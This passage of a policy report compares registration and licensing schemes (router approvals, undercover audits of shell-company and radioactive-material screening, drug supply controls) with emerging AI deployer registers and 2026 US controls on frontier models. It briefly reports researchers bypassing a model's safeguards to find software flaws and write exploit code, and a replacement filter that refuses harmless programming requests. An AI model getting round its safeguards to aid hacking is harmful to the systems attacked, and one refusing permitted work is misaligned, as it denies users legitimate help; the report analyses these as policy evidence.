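Netgear and Adtran received the first approvals on 14 April, 22 days after the rule took effect, and Amazon's eero followed eight days later. The FCC's (2026) announcement of eero's approval named the products and the end date but gave no reasons. By July, the FCC's (2026) published list had grown to eleven router firms. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reported approvals for three more in September, and Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reported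 two more in November.

| Approved in 2026 | Firms | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Netgear, Adtran | 1 October 2027 |
| 22 April | eero | 31 October 2027 |
| May | Calix, Nokia | 31 October 2027 |
| June | Alpha Networks, Sagemcom, Miri Technologies, Arcadyan, Hitron | 22 November to 18 December 2027 |
| 8 July | Vantiva | 3 January 2028 |
| By September | Asus, Comtrend, Husqvarna | 6 March 2028 for Asus |
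| November | Zyxel, EnGenius | May 2028 at the latest |

Netgear's approval covers whole series of products, including its main Nighthawk and Orbi lines, while Vantiva's covers a single model. Netgear can presumably add models to those series without another security review, but Vantiva would have to apply again. A firm with a broad approval therefore has lower costs for each new product, as Bell's competitors did once they could register a model and sell any number of copies.

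Netgear publicly praised the rule when the FCC announced it, according to CRN's *FCC Flags Foreign‑Built Routers As Security Threat, Tightens Import Rules*. The praise is consistent with Netgear expecting the rule to hurt its competitors more, but it is not evidence of favouritism. Netgear is a large American company with good reason to apply at once and the staff to do it. Nobody outside the government can check whether favouritism played a part, because officials do not publish their reasoning. Myle's *Asus Won't Reveal How It Escaped the US Router Ban* reports that Asus's commitment to manufacture in the United States is also secret.

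The best-known firm without an approval is TP-Link, a company with Chinese roots that may be the largest supplier of routers to American homes. It plans to assemble routers in Mississippi from as early as 2027. But Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, said in late November that the company still could not sell its newest models. Officials may have good reasons to refuse approval. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the rule formally applies to every country but is widely understood to target China. If so, the government could have restricted Chinese-controlled firms directly, as earlier entries on the Covered List did with Huawei and ZTE, without requiring other firms to apply.

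### Waivers and unfinished definitions

The FCC has had to correct the rule repeatedly. An earlier rule barred changes to any equipment on the Covered List, so listing all foreign routers would have stopped existing ones from getting security updates. The FCC waived that ban for them on the first day and later extended the waiver to 1 January 2029. Since May it has granted one-year waivers that let makers replace some parts in existing models, because the original parts were in short supply. In October it gave such a waiver to members of two cable industry associations (Telecompaper, *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*).

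In July the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) banned new devices containing certain electronic components from firms on the Covered List. The FCC also asked the public how to define foreign-made routers, four months after it had stopped authorising them. One option would count a router as American if it was made in the United States and at least 65 per cent of its components, by cost, were domestic. The FCC asked whether employing even one designer abroad should make a product foreign.

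A clear definition would help small makers most. A large firm can afford to hire lawyers when a rule is unclear or to redesign its supply chain several times, but a small one may have only enough money for one redesign.

### Prices, market shares and smaller makers

No published data yet show how the router rule has affected prices. In March the Associated Press's *Trump administration bans import of new foreign made routers* (2026) predicted shortages and probably higher prices once shops sold their existing stock. The forecast is reasonable, but old models are still on sale, and the 2026 parts shortages would push prices up even without the rule. Comparing prices with those in Canada or Britain could separate the rule's effect from that of the parts shortages, although a maker that sells the same models everywhere might raise its prices there too.

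Estimates of TP-Link's market share differ too much to give a starting point. Hively put it at roughly 10 per cent of the routers in American homes, while 9to5Mac's *Federal ban on TP-Link routers shelved, but Texas fights on* put it at about 65 per cent of the market. The second figure may count recent sales rather than routers in use, but that would explain only part of the gap.

How a ban on TP-Link's new models would affect market concentration depends on TP-Link's starting share, so that figure needs to be settled before the rule's effect can be measured. At 65 per cent, TP-Link alone would add 4,225 points to the HHI, and losing customers to several competitors would make the market less concentrated at first. At 10 per cent, it would add only 100 points, and the customers it lost would mostly strengthen larger firms.

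The evidence on smaller makers is also thin. Mobile Internet Resource Center's *Netgear becomes first router brand to receive conditional approval from the FCC* predicted that small firms would struggle with the requirements, especially if they manufacture in China. But the approved list includes less familiar companies, such as Miri Technologies, approved for one travel router. It also includes Husqvarna, better known for chainsaws and robotic lawnmowers, so firms outside the main router business can apply.

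But the FCC's notices list only approvals, so they do not show how many firms applied, gave up or never tried. Withdrawals can be common, and in the British crypto register they outnumbered approvals by about four to one. A start-up is also worse off than any firm on the FCC's list, because it has no older models to sell while it waits.

The required plan for American production is probably the highest barrier. A firm that sells 10,000 routers a year cannot easily justify a factory, and experts cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Domestic Manufacturing of Routers Unlikely in Near Term* doubted that even the industry as a whole would move production soon. A small firm could hire a contract manufacturer, if one opened in the United States. Otherwise, officials would have to accept a less ambitious plan from the firm, and applicants cannot tell from the guidance whether they will.

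### What the pair can prove

The two schemes seem to offer a neat test of published criteria against official discretion:

| | Telephones, 1975 | Routers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials check | Whether a model meets a technical standard | Whether a product and its maker pose an unacceptable risk |
| What applicants know | 112 pages of procedures and specifications | What to disclose, but not what is enough |
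| Who must comply | Every maker, including Bell | Makers of new models produced abroad |
| Existing products | Almost all telephone company equipment exempt | Authorised models stay on sale |
| Without approval | Customers can use a connecting unit | The maker cannot sell the model |

However, the telephone programme loosened a monopoly's control, while the router rule restricted a market that was already open. The programme could therefore hardly have reduced competition, and the router rule could hardly have increased it. Even a router rule with perfectly clear criteria would have kept some firms out, and a secretive telephone programme might still have let in more makers than Bell did.

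The aims differed too. Engineers could specify the voltage that would damage a telephone line and test a device against it. They cannot as easily test whether a foreign government might order a company to send out a malicious update in three years. Officials may also rely on secret intelligence, and publishing exactly what they look for could help a hostile supplier pass. Some discretion is therefore reasonable for routers. But these reasons do not justify keeping secret how much American manufacturing officials expect, since disclosing that would not help a hacker.

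The two cases show that a regulator can admit competitors to a sensitive network without letting an incumbent choose them, and that a security rule can take effect before officials have defined what it covers. They cannot show how much either scheme changed market shares, and the router rule is less than nine months old.

Routers must still meet the ordinary technical rules, so those rules can be compared with conditional approval in the same market. In October the FCC accused TP-Link of filing inaccurate documents and exceeding power limits on its new routers (Hill, 2026, *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear*). TP-Link can answer those charges with measurements, and if it is wrong it can fix the router. It has no such recourse if it fails to win conditional approval and is given no reason. The first conditional approvals end on 1 October 2027, when Netgear and Adtran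 will have to show officials progress on American production if they want an extension.

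## Undercover tests and outcome studies: does registration reduce misuse?

A register's harm to competition is justified only if the register restricts something. It can do this in four ways. Officials can screen applicants and turn away dangerous ones. Firms may be deterred from misconduct because officials know who they are. Investigators can use the records to trace whoever was responsible for an incident. The authority can also remove offenders. A register may do one of these well and fail at the others. For example, a register that accepts every complete filing screens nobody, but its records may still help the police trace an offender.

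Researchers and auditors have tested screening most directly, by posing as customers or applicants and counting how often they got through.

### Asking for anonymous companies

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most are legal, but criminals use shell companies with hidden owners to launder money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires authorities to be able to find the real owner. In practice, authorities rely on the identity documents that firms setting up companies are supposed to collect from their clients.

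Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether they do. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and asked which documents they would need. They assigned the wording at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to it. The main versions were:

- a baseline customer from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway;
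- a customer who worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan;
- a customer from Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which was meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing;
- a baseline customer who mentioned the FATF rule, in some cases along with penalties for breaking it;
- a baseline customer who offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

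Of the firms that replied, 22 per cent asked for no identification. Another 26 per cent accepted weaker proof than the standard requires, such as an uncertified copy of a passport. About a quarter asked for certified documents, and the rest refused to sell. Among the firms willing to sell, roughly seven in ten asked for some identification, but only about a third met the standard.

More than half of the emails got no reply. To check whether firms were ignoring customers who seemed suspicious, Findley and colleagues asked the silent firms whether they were still taking customers. More than 90 per cent ignored that harmless question too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

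### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

On average, a customer would have to approach about eight firms in rich countries, 12 in developing countries or 25 in tax havens to get one offer of a company without showing identification. Of the American firms that replied, 41.5 per cent asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in developing countries or tax havens.

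Since poor countries did better than rich ones, the rule can't be very expensive to enforce. Several countries that regulate company-formation firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them. This is the experiment's best evidence that licensing can work, but the researchers could randomise only the emails, not countries' laws. Tax havens had also faced years of foreign pressure to clean up.

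A country's laws were a fairly weak guide to what its firms did. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, scored countries on their laws against illicit finance and compared the scores with the email results. The laws accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in compliance, and American firms did much worse than American law suggests.

### Suspicious customers and threats of punishment

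The next table gives the results for the international sample as percentages of all emails sent.

| Customer's email | No reply | Offered a company with no identification | Required certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 5.4 | 15.3 |
| Mentioned the FATF rule | 48.6 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| Mentioned the rule and penalties | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
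| Offered extra payment | 49.9 | 6.0 | 14.2 |

Firms replied less often to suspicious customers but didn't ask them for more proof. The customer who posed a corruption risk received offers without identification as often as the baseline customer did. The customer with the terrorism profile received fewer such offers, mainly because more firms didn't reply.

Reminding firms of the rule made no significant difference, so ignorance was probably not the problem. Mentioning FATF penalties made no significant difference either. But when emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, offers without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Unlike the FATF, the tax authority can fine American firms. Deterrence seems to need an enforcer that can penalise the firm, though Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international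 law.

Findley and colleagues conclude that many firms will break the rules for money, though the evidence is mixed. Offers of extra payment made firms less likely to demand certified documents but not more likely to sell without any documents.

Banks did little better at telling customers apart. In a later experiment, reported in *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent banks thousands of account requests on behalf of shell companies with different levels of risk. Banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and the amount of money on offer made little difference. The researchers suspect that banks follow routines instead of assessing each customer.

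These experiments measured what firms said by email. The researchers did not buy companies in the main study, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

### Undercover applications for radioactive material

Government licensing has undergone similar tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states it authorises license the hospitals, builders and laboratories that use radioactive material. They sort quantities of the material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 quantity can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the system in three rounds with fictitious companies.

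| Report | What GAO tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Applied for two licences, one from the NRC and one from a state | The NRC granted one in about four weeks. GAO withdrew the other when the state announced a visit |
| 2016 | Applied for three licences, with an empty rented office for each | Officials refused two after visits and granted one |
| 2022 | Ordered category 3 material without a valid licence | Two sellers shipped it. A third order failed because someone spotted the fraud |

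GAO never took possession of any material. In 2022 it refused the deliveries on arrival, and the boxes went back to the sellers.

After the first round, the NRC suspended licensing while it worked out what had gone wrong, as Kutz, Aloise and Cooney told Congress in *Nuclear Security* (2007). In 2008 it stopped presuming that applicants were honest and ordered visits to all unknown applicants. It also built systems to track category 1 and 2 material and to verify buyers' licences. Those changes probably explain the better results in 2016. In the one case that still went wrong, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016).

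White (2016), writing for the NRC, reported that the licensing staff in that case had skipped required steps. The state quickly revoked the licence once officials knew about the fraud, and the NRC warned manufacturers, distributors and the other states that issue licences. However, officials learned of the fraud from GAO rather than from their own checks.

GAO made five applications over two rounds and obtained two licences. Officials had not visited the first successful applicant and had looked only superficially at the second. In the other three cases, a visit or the prospect of one was enough to stop the application. Five cases are very few. A determined criminal might have done better, because GAO deliberately left its offices bare, but might also have been deterred by the risk of arrest, which GAO's investigators had no reason to fear.

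Regulators changed much less after 2022. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says the agency reminded licence holders of their duties and planned tighter rules. Its staff proposed stronger checks on buyers' licences for category 3 material, but the commissioners could not reach a decision, and the agency dropped the proposal in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* reported that the NRC had still not added the security features GAO had recommended for licences.

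Suppliers of synthetic DNA did worse than the radioactive-material regulators. When the lab of the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt placed test orders, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Esvelt noted in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that screen orders had supplied them.

### Records that nobody checks

After the first shell-company experiment, Britain and the EU promoted public registers of companies' real owners. The registers should help investigators trace crimes, but they did not initially require proof of identity. Findley, Gullo and colleagues cite a British entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025.

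The same team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, with about 5,400 emails. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds covered different firms, so this does not prove that compliance got worse, but there is no sign that it improved. A register of owners could still have helped the police without changing how these firms behaved, but the experiment didn't measure that.

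The American opioid trade shows that widespread misuse can occur even when firms are registered. Every firm that makes, distributes or dispenses controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and distributors must report suspicious orders. Between 2006 and 2012, registered firms shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, according to DEA records that the Washington Post published in 2019. That is roughly 36 pills a year for every American. Doctors had prescribed many of the pills for real pain, so the total does not measure misuse.

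The distributors' record on suspicious orders is more damning. The Justice Department said in 2017 that McKesson, one of the three largest, had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from its Colorado warehouse between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, about one in 100,000. The DEA had its own sales data, but the department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond and had not used its data or its strongest enforcement powers effectively.

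The records did eventually allow tracing and helped states and cities sue. In 2022 the three largest distributors settled for up to $21 billion. The settlement also set up a clearinghouse that combines the three firms' data, because no single distributor could see everything a pharmacy was buying. For a register of deployers, this suggests comparing logs across firms while misuse is still going on, since tracing that takes a decade may compensate some victims but does little to protect them.

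### Removing suppliers

The best evidence on removal comes from methamphetamine, which illegal producers make from chemicals with legal uses. In 1993 Congress required distributors of certain chemicals to register with the DEA and let the agency revoke a registration without proving criminal intent. In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the chemicals used to make the drug nationwide.

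Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

The effects were mostly temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. The changes came so suddenly after the closures that another cause is unlikely, even though Dobkin and Nicosia had no unaffected country for comparison. Removing the main suppliers reduced harm to the public for roughly a year, until producers found other sources.

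Later laws restricted sales of cold medicines that contain the same chemicals. States adopted them at different times, which allows a better comparison. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent but find no evidence that people used less of the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker likewise concluded that making the medicines prescription-only can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they did not find an effect on price, perhaps because production moves out of state. The laws still did some good, because fewer laboratories means fewer fires and contaminated houses.

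Drug producers have since become harder to cut off. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide choice of substitute chemicals as one reason enforcement against synthetic drugs is difficult. An authority that removes a firm from a register therefore needs to consider how quickly the firm's customers could replace it. In 1995 this took a few months, far longer than a deployer's customers would need to switch to an open-weight model.

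Market concentration makes removing a firm more effective but can also make it harder. The 1995 closures had such a large effect because two firms supplied most of the market. But a regulator may be reluctant to remove a big legal firm that many people depend on. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 over unreported suspicious orders and $150 million in 2017 over similar failures. It also suspended controlled-drug sales from four warehouses but stayed in business. A small pharmacy with a comparable record would have been much easier to close. If a register of deployers drives out small firms, the authority may be left with firms it can't realistically strike off.

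### Harmless applicants who get refused

Screening can mistakenly admit a dangerous applicant or refuse a harmless one. When dangerous applicants are rare, even a fairly accurate screen refuses many more harmless applicants than dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 firms apply to a register and 20 of them intend harm. If officials catch 90 per cent of the dangerous firms and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the others, they will stop 18 dangerous firms and turn away 499 harmless ones. If they relax the test to wrongly refuse only 1 per cent, they will turn away about 100 harmless firms but might catch only 12 of the 20 dangerous ones.

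Which test is better depends on how much harm the extra six firms would do. People outside the firms bear that harm, and it can be large even when no one intends it. In 2019 an accidental release of a small amount of radioactive material at a University of Washington building in Seattle cost at least $156 million and closed the building for two years, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025).

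Wrongly refusing safe applicants harms them and their would-be customers, but this harm seldom appears in official statistics. FCA's *International perspectives on de-risking* reviewed more than 70 documents from around the world and found that most countries had only partial data on how many customers banks turn away as too risky. A regulator that counts only the dangerous applicants it let in will keep tightening the test.

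Screening also burdens some honest customers more than others. In the shell-company experiment, 55 per cent of emails from the baseline customer got a reply, compared with 46 per cent from the corruption profile and 42 per cent from the terrorism profile. Most real consultants from Uzbekistan or Lebanon are not criminals, but they would have received fewer replies because of where they came from and whom they worked for. The firms that did reply were no stricter about documents, so the screening inconvenienced honest foreigners and still let anonymous buyers through.

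Influence also affects whose complaints officials act on. *Blame Game*, a study of money-laundering rules and the banks that move money between countries, argues that people who criticized the rules as unfair had little effect for years, and that officials reconsidered only once large banks began cutting off smaller foreign banks. Small deployers turned away by a register would lack the large banks' leverage, so they would need written reasons and a right of appeal.

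Regulators can also avoid some wrongful refusals by not requiring low-risk users to apply. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to lighten its licensing of radioactive materials, partly through general licences. According to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026), these would let firms, hospitals and universities use certain materials under published rules without filing an application. This prevents wrongful refusals, but it also removes the visit before users start, which is the check that stopped GAO's fictitious companies.

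## AI operators already under registration or vetted access

In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public faces a lighter procedure if its product calls a model that officials have already examined, much as American generic drug makers can rely on the regulator's earlier finding about the original drug. By mid-2026, nearly 1,600 Chinese services had gone through the lighter procedure or the full one.

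### China's two procedures

A company that runs its own model for the public must complete a national *filing*, which is the heavier procedure despite its mild name. The company documents its training data and safety tests. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews this documentation, and then the national office does.

China's technical standard for the review requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second threshold limits wrongful refusals, which screening schemes seldom measure.

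An application that calls a filed model goes through local *registration* instead. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, describes the usual steps:

1. The company confirms that the exact model it calls has completed a filing. A brand name is not enough, because a provider may have filed one version and not another.
2. It obtains the filing number, the service agreement and technical documents from the model's provider.
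3. It asks the provincial office for the current form, since China has no uniform national checklist.
4. It submits a description of the product and its data flows, its content filters, its test results and working test accounts.
5. Officials may test the service and ask for changes.
6. The office issues a launch number, which the product must display.

Sabio expects this to take several weeks to several months and says no national rule sets a time limit. Sabio's company sells help with these procedures, so it has some reason to make them sound demanding. But both procedures work much like licences, because a company has no number to display until officials respond.

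The tests mostly concern unlawful content, such as political material and discrimination. The register therefore shows how a government can process many deployers, but it is poor evidence of how to restrict a capability like hacking.

### More filings than registrations

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the official totals for 2025, and Sabio gives those for June 2026. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

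| | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| Added in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added from January to June 2026 | 240 | 163 |
| Total on 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The pace has hardly changed since 2025. The CAC publishes new entries every couple of months, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April.

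Filings outnumber registrations, which is odd because one model can serve hundreds of applications. Some applications may have launched without registering, a practice the CAC's 2026 enforcement campaign targets. The rules are probably part of the reason too, because a company that fine-tunes a model, or runs a downloaded open-weight model for the public, generally needs the full filing. Many of the 988 filings may therefore come from deployers running their own versions of someone else's model.

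This arrangement favours companies that rent out filed models, because a deployer can avoid the heavier procedure by becoming their customer but then needs their paperwork to register. A generic drug maker, by contrast, can rely on the earlier finding without the original maker's help. China also generally bars applications that call an unfiled foreign model from the lighter route, which protects Chinese developers whatever the rule's purpose.

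### What the counts cannot show

The number of registrants is almost no guide to market concentration. A market with 988 registered services would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 10 if they all had equal sales, and about 2,700 if three of them had 30 per cent of sales each and the other 985 shared the rest.

Each entry is also a service, so one company can have several. The official lists omit applicants that officials refused or that gave up, and they do not show how long anyone waited. As Czechia's crypto register showed, a long list can also include many registrants that never competed with anyone.

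Sabio's examples of registrants include Tencent Music, the appliance maker Gree, the ride-hailing company Didi, an asset manager and two hospitals, which shows that organisations outside the AI industry can register. But Sabio picked them because they were notable, so the absence of small start-ups is little evidence about whether they can register too. No published study seems to link the filings to market shares, and the totals cannot show how many services China would have had without the rule.

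### The EU's database

The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of AI systems for uses the law calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The provider registers itself and its system before selling it.

Only some deployers have to register. A public authority, or anyone acting for one, must enter its contact details, link to the provider's entry, and summarise its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and privacy. If the system isn't in the database, the authority may not use it. McKernon and colleagues proposed this check by buyers. Police and border agencies register in a non-public section, while systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers.

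A private bank or recruiter that deploys the same system must supervise it and keep logs, but does not have to register. A bank that uses such a system to judge creditworthiness must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. Hacking is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the small security firm that sells network check-ups would not have to register.

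Small firms must follow the act, but on lighter terms. They can file shorter technical documents, pay lower assessment fees and get priority in regulatory sandboxes. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm it is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

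In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several amendments, and the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a compromise in May 2026:

- They postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.
- They extended many of the reliefs from firms with fewer than 250 employees to those with fewer than 750.
- They kept a filing that the Commission had wanted to abolish, for providers that decide their own system is not high-risk although its use is on the list.

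The last of these costs little but is important. Without it, a provider could take itself out of the scheme without officials ever knowing. Because of the delay, the database doesn't yet offer useful evidence on who registers or how registration affects competition.

### State laws for large developers

American state laws also leave deployers unregulated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered computing providers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Across the states, bills that required roughly what the big companies already did became law, while more demanding ones failed.

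The main duties in California and New York fall on developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York has already opened registration for these developers, before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, a duty that legislators in California and New York considered and dropped.

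California's $500 million revenue threshold is unlikely to keep small firms out. Even a hypothetical $2 million audit would cost a developer just above the threshold only 0.4 per cent of its revenue. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting in two. Too few developers have revenue near $500 million for researchers to detect firms bunching just below it.

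But revenue is a poor measure of danger, for the reasons given in Kaplow's model. A developer could give away a powerful open-weight model, earn very little from it and stay below the revenue threshold. New York's register will also leave out companies that only run models, since even a deployer with billions in revenue need not register unless it has trained a frontier model.

### American controls on Mythos and Fable

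The federal government went further in 2026, though through letters and requests rather than a register.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on advanced AI that disclaims mandatory licensing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both, and Anthropic switches them off |
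| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 9 July | OpenAI's public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 August | Officials show invited companies a voluntary framework |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations |

According to The Next Web, an earlier, stricter draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, but Trump dropped it in May because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access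 for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even a foreign employee in the United States. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

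The government's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cites the letter. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

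Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable took away almost no capability that attackers could have gained by this method. Anthropic ran those tests itself, and officials could reasonably have worried that one bypass meant others existed. But nobody had found a general way around the safeguards in thousands of hours of testing before the launch.

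Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so part of the settlement's burden falls on honest users.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions had said that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give Commerce the power it seemed to claim in the letter. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down. The controls ended within three weeks, so the legal question remained largely unsettled.

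Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but objects that the directive followed no such process.

### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) added that officials would approve customers case by case and that the delay was meant to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats.

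OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. OpenAI announced the public launch after government scientists had tested the model. Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

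The official was formally right, because OpenAI could launch if officials did nothing, which makes the arrangement notification rather than a licence. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's product off the market under threat of criminal penalties. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this made later cooperation voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement de facto licensing.

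In one way this is worse for a developer than an ordinary licence, which would normally come with at least a document, stated conditions and a way to appeal. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and, according to a person close to the company quoted by the Miami Herald, had received approval to deploy it. Three days later the company lost the right to serve foreign users.

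Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government has kept the August framework private, although the order classified only the test and its threshold. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It leaves out open-weight models, and probably many companies with less advanced systems.

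*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports disagreement over whether the framework helps or hurts smaller developers. Developers outside it avoid up to 30 days of review, which could help them catch up. But customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved, and makers of open-weight models do not know whether they could submit theirs. The worry about customers seems realistic, since many websites dropped small suppliers after GDPR to avoid blame. That effect largely faded within a year, though, and nobody has measured a similar one for AI models.

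A public rulebook would probably settle much of this argument. A government has good reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, since developers could otherwise train for them, but that does not justify hiding who must take the test or what happens after a high score.

The government's role in GPT-6 Astra's release is less clear. In September, Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" hacking level in OpenAI's safety rules, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to members of the Daybreak Access programme and that paying customers would get it within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

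### Suppliers that vet their own customers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) describes a programme that relaxes some safeguards for security professionals who prove their identity. Researchers who need a more permissive model can ask to join a further, invitation-only level. In April the company announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

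Anthropic was much more selective with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. In April it released the model to about 40 organisations it had chosen through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late June the programme had grown to about 100 organisations.

Much of the contrast between the two companies arose because OpenAI was loosening the safeguards on models similar to those it already sold, while Anthropic was holding back a model with hacking skills that no public product could match. When OpenAI reached a similar level with Astra, it also kept the strongest abilities for a small group.

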